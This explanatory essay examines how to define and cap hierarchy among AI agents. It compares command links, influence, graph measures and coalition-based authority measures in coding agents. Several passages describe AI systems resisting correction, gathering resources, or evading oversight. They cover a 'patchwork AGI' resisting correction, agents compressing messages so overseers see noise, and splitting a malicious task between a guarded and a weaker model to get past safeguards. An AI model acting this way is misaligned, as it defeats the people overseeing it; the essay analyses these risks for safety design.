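# Formal authority and de facto influence in defining hierarchy among AI agents

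## What a limit on hierarchy among AI agents would limit

A hierarchy limit is a rule that caps how far some AI agents in a group may stand above others. It might allow at most two levels of command, or forbid any agent from approving another's work. It is one of a family of proposals for keeping groups of agents safe, motivated by the worry that a group can be dangerous even if each member is harmless when tested alone. Writing such a rule requires defining what it means for one agent to stand above another. This is harder than it looks, because an agent with no right to command others can still end up determining what they do.

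### Agents that direct other agents

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. The model reads a text, called its context, and proposes an action, such as running a search or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. In larger jobs, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task among sub-agents, which may delegate further. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes this as a chain along which authority passes from the user to the orchestrator, then to a sub-agent, and finally to a tool.

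An agent acquires subordinates when somebody gives it a tool that starts other agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works like this. The main agent writes a message that describes a sub-task. A sub-agent starts with that message and a fresh context, does the work with the tools its configuration permits, and sends back a summary. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the purpose is to keep search results, logs and file contents from flooding the main agent's context. As a side effect, the main agent sets the task but learns about the work mostly from the sub-agent's summary. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described the pattern as widely supported in coding agents.

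Teams of this kind usually have between a handful and a few dozen members, but some groups had grown far larger by the autumn of 2026. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts that in July hundreds of agents built by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that they formed teams and divided up the work without being prompted. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents, by its own count, had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Training helps explain this cooperation. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together.

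So the designer no longer always decides how agents are organised. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, had expected people to decide how agents should delegate and organise. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he took that back and concluded that organising work is one more thing AI can learn. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes informal trials in which researchers told 50 agents to build a civilisation in a video game within three hours. The colony drifted into bureaucracy, and four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. When the researchers set teams against each other, they judged that the agents running on Anthropic's Claude had a single leader but made decisions roughly democratically, while OpenAI's agents behaved more like a hive. A few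 games, reported second-hand, prove little about agents in general, but they suggest that agents can develop offices and leaders that wouldn't appear in any orchestrator's settings.

### Why anyone would want a limit

Engineers build hierarchies because they work. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) summarises earlier research as finding that layered organisations tend to be more efficient overall than groups of equals, but somewhat fragile, since a central decision-maker is a single point of failure.

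The first argument against such hierarchies concerns power. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, may first arrive as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall well short of it. Such a group could gather resources, outcompete everyone else in the market where agents trade their services, and use those resources to resist correction. The paper therefore calls for measures to stop any agent, orchestrator, owner of agents or collective from amassing an outsized share of power and computing resources.

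Groups can also do things that none of their members can. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A assembles the results. None of the four can do financial analysis alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a more dangerous combination. One narrow system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals could together design dangerous compounds far beyond the abilities of any one of them. In February 2025 they called the subject speculative and knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models. The attack on Hugging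 Face may be such an example.

Accountability is another concern. When a decision has passed through many agents, perhaps no single agent bears full responsibility for the outcome, and an investigator has to trace the harm back through a long series of exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues use an old term for this, the problem of many hands.

Some of these worries support a hierarchy limit better than others. Agents must be connected to gain collective abilities, but none has to rank above another. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might emerge with no central orchestrator, through agents that borrow or buy one another's skills. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues showed how an attacker can divide a malicious task between two ostensibly safe models. A capable model with strict safeguards does the difficult part, and a weaker model with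 fewer safeguards does the part that the capable one would refuse. Neither model ranks above the other, so a hierarchy limit would not apply to them.

Accountability may even favour hierarchy, because a clear chain of command shows an investigator where to look, which a group of equals does not. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money on a person's behalf, uses the chain of command in this way. It attaches to every request for review an ordered list of the agent's superiors, ending with the human at the top. Concentrated power is therefore the only reason for a limit that concerns rank itself.

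### What existing proposals would cap

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes structural controls related to a limit on hierarchy, though it does not cap the number of levels. Agents would trade in sub-markets separated by firewalls, so an agent in the sub-market for running code could not directly call one in the sub-market for data access; the request would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. The paper also proposes dynamic capability caps. Automated monitors would look for warning signs, such as one collective taking over the computing resources, an agent creating new agents at a high rate, or a sudden jump in success on test tasks. If a measure crossed its threshold, the system could quarantine the agents or ration their resources.

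Graph analysis is the proposal that comes closest to measuring hierarchy. Overseers would map which agents interact with which, then search the map for sub-groups that are forming a stable, closely connected "intelligence core". Such a map can show that a group is consolidating without showing which agent, if any, leads it. To find powerful agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with methods that sociologists use on human networks and also accounting for each agent's tools and resources. This approach needs more research before a regulator could apply it.

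The paper also gives a reason to doubt that limiting the number of levels would achieve much. Digital agents communicate so fast that one coordinator can in principle deal with every participant directly, so they need deep hierarchies less than companies do. An orchestrator with 10,000 direct subordinates has only one level beneath it. A rule that allowed two levels would permit this arrangement, even though one agent directs all the others.

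Enforcing any of these controls requires some central infrastructure, so limiting hierarchy among agents means placing something above all of them. Tomašev and colleagues concede that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture that infrastructure.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) worried about the group rather than the individual. He observed that, from a chimpanzee's point of view, the danger came from cultural evolution making millions of humans together much more intelligent, not from one human clever enough to take over the world. He argues that developers who train a single AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn, and he calls the resulting system a collective AGI. Such a collective could redesign its own structure to improve the flow of information, whereas the parts of a single trained system fit together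 much more rigidly. This matters for any limit on hierarchy because the collective's structure could change after an inspector approves it.

The control Ngo discusses is a limit on communication. Members of a collective have to pass information to one another, and people might find these exchanges easier to interpret if developers restricted how much members could send. In a comment under the essay, Donald Hobson pointed out that agents short of bandwidth would compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it. Ngo proposes no cap on levels of hierarchy either. He is unsure whether a collective would be more dangerous than a single system of equal ability, because members with different goals may work against each other, but competition among them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

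Some engineering documents set explicit caps on levels. Anthropic lets sub-agents in Claude Code start their own sub-agents down to three layers below the main conversation, and withholds the tool for starting others from nearly all agents in the bottom layer. The model cannot start another sub-agent while 20 are running. For Codex, a rival to Claude Code, OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of one, which allows the main agent to have sub-agents but does not allow those sub-agents to have their own. It also gives a default limit of six open threads. OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent work through a user's own computer and accounts, uses the cap to define roles. An agent at the lowest permitted level is a leaf, and an agent above that level is an orchestrator. Each agent may have five active children. *AESP* sets a maximum depth of five. Most of these numbers are defaults that a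 user can change.

None of the stated reasons for these limits is about one agent gaining power over others. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which cost money, take time and make the system less predictable. OpenClaw's limit is meant to prevent "runaway fan-out" from one orchestrator. Muruaga includes delegation depth among six ceilings enforced by software outside the model, and he is concerned about an attacker taking over one agent in the chain. Permissions can only stay the same or narrow at each step down the chain, so the attacker can do no more damage than that agent's position allows.

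*AESP* comes closer with a rule that all requests for review go to the human principal and that a parent agent cannot approve its own sub-agent's request. The parent keeps its place in the tree but loses the right to approve such requests, which usually comes with that place.

Among these works, the ones most concerned with power among agents propose no cap on levels of hierarchy, and the existing caps serve mainly to save resources and improve security. Anyone who wants to use such caps to address power among agents needs an argument that levels are the right thing to count.

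### The right to decide and control over decisions

A cap on levels applies to entries in a system's settings. These entries record *formal authority*, which is a right, granted by the system's rules, to give another agent binding instructions or to approve or reject its work. A *command link* is a recorded connection that gives one agent this right over another. A hierarchy limit is *structure-based* if it is stated in terms of links, levels or roles. A major advantage of such a limit is that an inspector can check it before the agents do anything.

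*De facto influence* is a much wider notion than formal authority. It covers any effect that one agent has on what another does, whether or not a rule grants it. Agents in nearly every useful group influence one another, so a rule against all influence would prohibit working together. An agent that announces the time influences every agent that keeps a schedule by it, but it cannot get them to do anything in particular. *Control*, which is what people usually fear, is influence strong and flexible enough for one agent to steer another towards the first agent's ends across a range of choices. A limit can also be *outcome-based*, meaning that it refers to what agents can bring about or whose choices prevail. Such a limit targets control more directly, but an inspector cannot check compliance from the agents' settings alone.

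Economists have studied the same gap in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, real authority depends on who is informed. For example, a board may have the right to choose a supplier but approve whatever the purchasing manager recommends, because only the manager has studied the offers. The organisation chart would correctly show the board's authority but give a poor idea of who picks the supplier.

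Research on artificial agents can make a similar distinction. Moore treats the distribution of control authority and the flow of information as different dimensions of a system's design. He notes that in a group without a fixed leader, an agent with a critical piece of information may effectively become the leader, like the informed member of a flock.

If a designer deletes every command link in a group, control can still return by at least four routes. One is *deference*, which means following another agent's view because of who it is or how someone has labelled it, rather than because of the reasons it gives. Claude Code has a precaution against something similar. When a sub-agent returns a report as its result, the software places it under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside are the sub-agent's words and carry no authority from the user. The header is useful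 only if the main agent might otherwise take such text for an order. The main agent would then be deferring to its own subordinate, and influence would run against the direction of the command link between them.

An agent with no rank can still change what other agents do by persuading them with reasons, good or bad. Understanding AI asks whether agents might start convincing one another to pursue goals that none of their users wanted, but does not answer the question.

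An *information bottleneck* is an agent or channel through which others must get the information they act on. A common example is a sub-agent that reads forty files and returns one paragraph. It can influence a decision without special standing or skill in argument, because whatever it leaves out can't affect the decision unless somebody goes back to the files.

Finally, several agents may rely on the same model, memory, tool or data source, which makes it a *shared dependency*. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's own sub-agents run by default on the same model as the agent that started them. Tomašev and colleagues describe many agents looking things up in a common database. One agent that fills it with redundant or unverified summaries makes retrieval less accurate for all the others, without sending them any messages. When agents share a model, it may be wrong to look for a leader inside the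 group, because the model can lead ten agents to make the same choice without any of them influencing another.

### The summariser example

A hypothetical team illustrates the difficulty. Three workers, A, B and C, choose between plans X and Y by majority vote. No agent may command another or veto another's work. All the available information about the plans is in a set of outside reports, which only a fourth agent, the summariser S, reads. S has no vote, but it sends each worker a non-binding recommendation of either X or Y.

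If S recommends X, each worker picks X with probability 0.9. If S recommends Y, each worker picks X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.8. Given S's recommendation, the workers choose independently, so someone who knows the recommendation learns nothing more about B's choice from seeing A's.

Several different situations could produce the probabilities in the example, so nobody could identify the situation from the probabilities alone. The workers may follow S because of its title, because it argues well, or because they have nothing else to go on. S may be reporting honestly, or it may prefer plan X and recommend it whatever the reports contain. All four agents may be copies of one model, or they may come from four different companies.

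This team has no command links, and the depth caps in Claude Code, Codex and *AESP* would all allow it. Each worker is free to ignore S, and occasionally one does. But reading S's message is a better way to predict the team's decision than studying any of the three voters. Five views of hierarchy differ on what this means for S's position, and so on how to judge whether the team is flat. They are based respectively on rights of command, power over outcomes, causal control, the number of actors that are actually separate, and judgement of the particular case.

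## The view that hierarchy is the chain of command

On this view, one agent ranks above another only if it has formal authority over that agent. The summariser's team is therefore flat and would comply even with a total ban on hierarchy.

When a rule depends on a definition of hierarchy, somebody has to apply that definition, preferably before the agents have done any harm. Designers write command links into a configuration file, a prompt or a program, so an inspector can list and count them before the agents start. Two inspectors with the same files should get the same count. To limit influence, an inspector would need to run the team, measure who affected whom and decide how much was too much, and the answer might change with the next task.

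Declared links also let operators check before deployment whether a design complies and tell each agent what it may not do. A limit on influence is less predictable for the agents under it. If an agent usually gives good advice, others will follow it more often, and the agent could breach the limit for that reason alone.

Software can also enforce a limit on command. An agent in Claude Code can't acquire subordinates if it lacks the tool to do so, and a parent agent under *AESP* can't approve its own sub-agent's request, however persuasive either agent is.

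### How organisation languages record authority

Researchers were specifying organisations for software agents long before agents ran on language models. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) presented the language MOISE+ and illustrated it with a football team. The designer defines roles, such as coach, goalkeeper and attacker, and an agent that takes on a role accepts its constraints.

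Three kinds of link can connect one role to another. An acquaintance link lets an agent in the first role hold information about agents in the second, a communication link lets it send them messages, and an authority link lets it control them. Authority implies communication, and communication implies acquaintance, but the reverse implications do not hold. The coach has authority over the players and so may also message them, while the players may message one another without gaining any authority. In these terms, S would have a communication link to each of the three workers but no authority link to any of them.

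A separate part of the specification states what each role may or must do. A permission allows an agent in a role to commit to a mission, which is a set of goals, and an obligation requires it to. In the football example, the goalkeeper has permission to start a rehearsed attack, and once it does, the midfielders and attackers are obliged to take part. Hübner and colleagues call this a kind of social power, since an agent that starts such a plan can force others to commit to its missions. An inspector who counted only authority links would miss this form of command, even though the system's rules grant it. A sound limit on command would have to cover every rule by which one agent's action creates a duty for another.

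*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies MOISE+ to agents that learn by trial and error. It treats the links between roles as inherent in the roles themselves, and works only with roles, missions, permissions and obligations. An inspector would therefore have to reconstruct the chain of command from the obligations.

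*S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) describes software that holds agents to a MOISE+ specification. A central manager program records who plays which role. It rejects a request to take on a role if the group already has the maximum number of agents in that role, or if the agent already has an incompatible role. Each agent also has an interface that sends messages only along communication links. In a later version of the language, which *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) sets out formally, the designer can choose what happens when an agent breaks certain rules. By default the software blocks the action, but the designer can instead oblige an agent to deal with the breach. A designer could therefore use the language's existing features to write a simple hierarchy limit, such as one manager per group or a ban on managers acting as critics.

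The 2005 software had two gaps. An agent could write to anyone by bypassing the software's interface and using the underlying messaging system directly. The authority link was also the only element of the specification that the software did not ensure. Hübner and colleagues thought ensuring it would probably mean changing how the agents reason.

The gap in authority matters less for a hierarchy limit than it may appear to, because the limit has to stop agents from commanding without permission, and the software doesn't need to make subordinates obey. Stopping a command is easy when it works through the software, as a veto on a payment does. It is much harder when the command is only a sentence in a message, because it works through the recipient's readiness to obey, and the software can only take away the channel that carries the message.

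### What a cap could count

A chain of command can be measured as a graph in which each agent is a point and each command link is an arrow from superior to subordinate. The simplest measure to cap is depth, the number of links in the longest chain of command. Another is the span of control, the number of direct subordinates one agent has. Capping only one leaves the other unlimited, but capping both limits how many agents can be under one superior. If each agent has at most five direct subordinates and there are at most three levels below the top, one agent can command at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 others.

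The sociologist David Krackhardt proposed a finer test in 1994. He compared real organisations with an ideal hierarchy called an out-tree, in which, as LibreTexts' *Krackhardt's Graph Theoretical Dimensions of Hierarchy* explains, everyone except the boss has exactly one direct superior. He broke this ideal into four conditions and scored how closely a group meets each:

- Connectedness: if we ignore the direction of the arrows, there is a path between any two members.
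- Hierarchy, in a narrow sense: if one member can reach another by following the arrows, the second cannot reach the first.
- Efficiency: the group has no more links than it needs to hold together, which is one fewer than the number of members.
- Least upper boundedness: any two members have a closest common superior, who may be one of the two.

All four scores equal 1 only when the graph is an out-tree, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software. The scores measure resemblance to a textbook organisation chart, so it is awkward to set a cap on them. If one manager commands three workers and a designer puts a second manager over the same three, the efficiency score falls because the group now has more links than it needs. By that score the group has become less hierarchical, although it has three more command links than before.

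Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, wanted a single number that would work on networks of every kind. They noted that no definition of hierarchy is widely accepted, and hoped that a good measure might help people find one. Theirs begins with each member's reach, C(i), which is the share of the other members that member i can get to by following arrows, directly or through others. If the group has N members and C_max is the greatest reach of any of them, the global reaching centrality (GRC) is

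GRC = Σᵢ [C_max − C(i)] / (N − 1)

The formula subtracts each member's reach from the greatest reach, adds up the differences, and divides by the largest possible total. The score is high when one member reaches many others who reach hardly anyone. It is 0 when all members have the same reach, whether each reaches everybody or nobody.

The summariser example has four agents, so N − 1 = 3. The command graph has no arrows, so every agent has a reach of 0 and a shortfall of 0, and the score is 0. On the communication graph, arrows run from S to A, B and C. S can reach all three others, so its reach is 3/3 = 1, while each worker's reach is 0. The shortfalls are 0 for S and 1 for each worker, which gives a score of (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, the maximum. Under the same formula, the team is therefore either perfectly flat or as hierarchical as a group can be, depending on which graph is used.

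Other arrangements of four agents show how little the measures have in common:

| Arrangement | Depth | Most outgoing links from one agent | GRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent linked to the other three | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A chain of four | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One agent linked to the other three, and each of them linked back | No longest chain, because the links form loops | 3 | 0 |

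The chain is the deepest of these structures, but it has a lower GRC than the star, in which one agent is linked directly to all the others, because the second and third agents in the chain can also reach at least one other agent. A cap on depth would therefore lead a designer to flatten the chain into a star, while a cap on GRC would favor the chain over the star.

The last row matters for communication graphs. If the three workers can reply to S, each can reach the other two through S, so all four have the same reach and the score drops from 1 to 0, even though the workers may follow S's recommendations as often as before. Since most sub-agents report back to whoever started them, a communication graph with plain arrows would make many ordinary teams look flat. Mones and colleagues define a version that weights each arrow by the strength of the connection. But somebody would have to estimate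 those strengths by watching the agents at work, so the inspector could no longer do the whole check in advance.

In human organisations too, the hierarchy score depends on what the arrows mean. When Mones and colleagues scored real networks, they pointed each arrow from the member with the greater effect to the member with the smaller one. If B trusts A, the arrow runs from A to B. Food webs scored between 0.72 and 0.96. Networks of trust inside three organisations, including the energy company Enron, scored between 0.01 and 0.05, which is consistent with the many loops in such networks. An organisation chart is usually a tree, and random trees in the same study averaged 0.997. So a company could easily score close to 1 on its chart and close to 0 on its network of trust.

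Someone who identifies hierarchy with command can consistently reply that the command graph is the right one to use, because only its arrows represent a right to command. In some systems the choice hardly matters. Moore points out that certain frameworks let an agent talk only to its parent and its children, so messages travel along the same tree as orders. In others, authority forms a hierarchy while messages move freely, and the two graphs can differ as much as they do for S. No formula can settle which graph to use, so choosing the command graph requires an argument that command links matter in a way that other connections don't.

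### An experiment on one command link

Some evidence that they do comes from an experiment at Leiden University, reported in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026). Teams of five agents wrote business reports on gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher gathered the material, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer drafted the report, a Critic checked it, and a Manager passed the work along. The agents shared a workspace.

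In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject an agent's output and require that agent to revise it, at most twice per run, a power the researchers call loop-back authority. In the flat team, the Manager could only comment, and was told in its prompt that it had no authority to reject work or make anyone redo a task. Each of 43 laptops went through each kind of team once, for a total of 86 runs. For any one laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams. Agachan and colleagues use the vocabulary of MOISE+ to describe the teams as sharing every role and communication link but differing in one authority link. A measure based on communication links alone would therefore give both teams the same score.

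Organisation theory suggested that a manager's orders would sharpen a report, but studies of language models suggested that a model told to revise would give in to the criticism and write vaguer, more cautious text.

A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports higher on utility, at 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (p = 0.009), and it held whichever judge the researchers left out. Flat teams' reports also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on clarity (p = 0.030), but this result was less robust and fell just short of significance under an alternative test. Reports from the two kinds of team were about equally long, but the hierarchical teams' reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The hierarchical teams also used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The reports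 did not differ in the accuracy of the laptops' specifications, because nearly all of them got every specification right.

The researchers traced the gap to the revisions. Before the Manager intervened, the hierarchical Writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised, the second draft had about two more hedging words per thousand than the first. The typical revision kept 88 per cent of the previous draft. The Writer left its analysis mostly unchanged but softened the claims and added qualifications.

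A worker that ignored the Manager faced no penalty, and the Writer once handed back its draft unchanged. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the compliance came from the models themselves. However, the software enforced part of the Manager's right. When the Manager rejected a draft, the program sent the task back to the Writer whether or not the Writer agreed with the criticism. The Writer had to take another turn, but it could choose whether to follow the Manager's instruction.

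This supports the command view up to a point. Two teams with the same communication links produced measurably different work, and the text changed after one agent used its authority over another. Unused authority seems to have had little effect. In 11 hierarchical runs the Manager never sent anything back, and those reports scored slightly higher than their flat counterparts. Eleven runs are too few to establish a difference, and because the Manager chose when to send work back, it may have left these runs alone because the work was already good.

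The two teams also differed in more than the Manager's authority. The hierarchical Manager read the whole workspace after every step, while the flat Manager saw only the latest output, so the Manager with more authority also had more information. The hierarchical team could take 15 steps and the flat team 9. More importantly, the flat Writer never got a second turn. Nobody knows whether it would have hedged just as much after a friendly, non-binding comment and a chance to revise. If it would have, the criticism and the second attempt changed the text, and the right to command was incidental. Agachan and colleagues propose a follow-up that tests negotiation between peers without authority, which would help to answer this. Other experiments, on whether agents follow leaders with no right to command, are also relevant.

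The quality scores also call for some caution. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat report in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties, which is close to chance, and one of them preferred the hierarchical reports more often. The counts of hedging words don't depend on a judge, but they include both evasion and honest uncertainty without separating them.

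For a hierarchy limit, the most useful result may be that removing the right to reject work saved money on this task without measurably harming quality. That may not carry over to tasks where a manager can check the answers. Agachan and colleagues cite a layered system called OrgAgent that reportedly beat flat teams at reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning questions. They recommend giving a manager the right to reject work only when it can verify something. The experiment provides little evidence about the danger that motivates a limit, since the Manager had no aims of its own to impose on the others.

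### What a partial rule is worth

The main objection to capping command links is that it does not limit any other kind of influence. S can steer three voters without having a command link to any of them. Deleting command links may also change less than expected. If a designer removes a manager's right to reject work, the manager may still send the same instructions to the same workers. Workers who tend to follow instructions even when they are free to refuse may carry on as before. An inspector would then record that the chain of command was gone, even though the manager still directed the workers.

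Defenders of a cap can reply that an enforceable partial rule is better than an unenforceable complete one. Courts commonly bar judges from hearing a close relative's case. A judge may care more about an old friend than about a brother, but few people would scrap the rule for that reason, since kinship is much easier to check than affection. A cap on command links, though also partial, would remove vetoes, rights of approval and powers to start or stop other agents, leaving influence that its targets can at least decline. In the summariser example, each worker goes against S's recommendation at least one time in ten. If S could issue orders that the software carried out whatever the workers chose, that share would be zero.

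This reply justifies some structure-based limits, especially on powers that work through software, such as approving payments or starting new agents, but it doesn't justify assuming that nobody controls a team that passes the check. If operators relaxed their monitoring because a team had no command links, S's position would be more dangerous under the rule than without it. The reply also assumes that agents won't adapt to the cap, for instance by splitting one powerful agent into several that each stay within it.

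The reply also assumes that a broader rule can't be enforced. But payments, votes and deployments leave records, and an inspector may be able to work out in advance which agents could cause them. If so, a broader rule could work too.

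## The view that hierarchy is who can bring about which outcomes

On this view, an agent's rank depends on what it can make happen. If one agent can release a payment by itself and another can only request it, the first ranks above the second for payments, regardless of their titles or whether either can give the other orders. A hierarchy limit would then cap what any one agent can bring about without others' cooperation.

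The best argument for such a limit is that roles and permission labels are often a poor guide to what their holders can do. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways this happens. A program labelled "executor" may be unable to execute anything if another program can refuse. An "administrator" with no part in the normal procedure may be able to cause the action alone by installing an update or switching off a check. A request can also fail at a later step after being approved, or succeed by another route without approval. The paper recommends starting from the action and working out every group of participants that could cause it.

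Wu and colleagues tried this on a model of a protocol from Havenlon, the security company where they work. Five independently controlled parts of the system had to contribute for the action to happen by the ordinary route. When they included the power to replace a certificate, they found a combination of three that was enough. Someone who inspected only the ordinary workflow would therefore have overestimated the number of checks. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and it leaves open whether systems in actual use have further routes.

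A limit on outcomes also covers cases that a cap on command links would miss. Suppose neither of two agents may command the other, but only one has the password to a company's customer database. That agent can delete every customer record, and the other can't. Since hierarchy limits are meant to address concentrated power, this difference seems more important than who reports to whom.

### Three kinds of power over outcomes

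A limit might cap what an agent *could* bring about, even if it never does. This makes sense if the worry is that an agent will seize control, because it would need to use a dangerous ability only once.

Alternatively, it might cap how often an agent's proposals actually prevail. Experimenters have measured this by scoring how far other agents adopt each agent's proposals. In the summariser example, if S recommends X, the majority chooses X with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If S recommends Y, the majority chooses Y with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. S's proposals usually win, although S cannot put either plan into effect. However, a high success rate does not prove power, because an agent that guesses what the majority already wants and proposes it can have a perfect record without changing anything.

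A limit might also cap what the group can achieve together. That would address the worry about collective abilities, but a group of equals can have such abilities too, so such a cap isn't really a limit on hierarchy.

What an agent can do alone, what the group can do together, and how often an agent's proposals succeed can change independently. A company that requires a second signature on payments reduces what each employee can do alone, but the company can still make the same payments. If one employee's requests always get the second signature, that employee's proposals succeed as often as before.

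### Minimal sufficient coalitions

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) presented a way to measure which outcomes AI agents could bring about, individually and together. The inspector first declares a list of outcomes, called an authority portfolio, and uses the same list for every system being compared. Each entry specifies a result but not the tool that produces it. For instance, replacing a password counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

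Next, the inspector works out who could achieve each outcome. The participants may be people or AI agents, as long as the inspector can tell their contributions apart. A set of participants is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members achieve it without anyone else. A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if it lost any member.

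Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can pay the client. If the handler has direct access, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If a reviewer must also approve the payment, the only minimal sufficient coalition is the handler and the reviewer. A colleague who only watches belongs to no minimal sufficient coalition, because the payment can go ahead without them.

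Agents may start and stop while a system runs, so the inspector collects the minimal coalitions from every situation the settings allow. The inspector records that an agent can delete a database alone if it can do so in even one of these situations.

The method then produces three measures. If the list has N outcomes, and the system can achieve R of them, these are:

- System Authority: v = R / N
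- Authority Separation: m̄ = (1/R) Σ m(x), where m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition that can achieve outcome x, and the sum covers the R achievable outcomes
- Principal Authority: a(p) = (1/N) Σ 1/d(p, x), where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes participant p, and the sum covers all N outcomes

If no minimal coalition for x includes p, p scores 0 for x. In the bank, giving the handler access to payments raises System Authority from 0 to 1. Adding the reviewer leaves System Authority at 1, raises Authority Separation from 1 to 2, and lowers the handler's score from 1 to 1/2.

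Codex has a mode called Ask for approval, in which the user must authorise certain actions. On a list of 599 outcomes, the assistant could achieve 318 alone, which earns it one point each. It could achieve another 279 only with the user's approval, which earns it half a point each, and it could not achieve the last two at all. Its Principal Authority is therefore

a = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

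The user gets half a point for each of the 279 shared outcomes and nothing for the rest, for a score of 139.5 / 599 = 0.233.

These scores describe capacity, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose A can achieve an outcome alone, while B and C can achieve it only together. Then A scores 1, and B and C score 1/2 each, even though A needs neither of them.

### What 13 configurations could do

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. They examined 599 outcomes, ranging from reading files to changing access rights and business records. They studied each program's source code and carried out the operations in simulated environments, supplying the reviewers' decisions themselves. The table gives the results for nine configurations. Its middle columns count outcomes by the smallest number of participants needed.

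| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Not achievable | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with AI reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
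| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with AI reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |

The system could achieve only two more outcomes in Codex's Full Access mode than in Ask mode. But the share of listed outcomes that the assistant could achieve alone rose from 53 per cent in Ask to 100 per cent in Full Access.

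OpenCode has a Build mode for doing work and a Plan mode for preparing it. Both modes allowed the same outcomes, although Plan mode looks less powerful in the settings because its agent lacks the ordinary tool for editing files. That agent keeps the command line, which can also change files, and it can delegate to other agents that have the command line. A single agent could achieve everything that either mode allowed. Gemini's Plan mode does remove the command line, which cut the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

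Codex also has a mode in which an AI reviewer called Guardian decides on requests in place of the user. Guardian can run some operations itself, although its label suggests that it only approves or rejects requests. It could achieve 134 outcomes alone, 104 of which consisted of reading something. Its score was therefore (279/2 + 134) / 599 = 0.457, almost twice the human reviewer's 0.233.

These results weaken the objection that nobody can enforce a limit on outcomes in advance, because Chen and colleagues worked out what each configuration made possible without waiting for an agent to misbehave. This took far more work than counting levels of command, since they had to settle 7,787 combinations of outcome and configuration (599 × 13). Their answers apply only to the versions they examined.

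Mistakes also tend to make a system look safer than it is. If an inspector overlooks a route to an outcome, the system may be able to do more than the inspector reports, or need fewer participants to do it. The measured v is therefore a lower bound, and the measured number of participants for each outcome is an upper bound. A system could pass a rule that requires two participants just because nobody had found how one agent could act alone.

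### When another agent is another check

Adding an agent to a team can have opposite effects on the concentration of power. In *authority replication*, the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone. In *authority separation*, the existing agent can no longer act without the new one.

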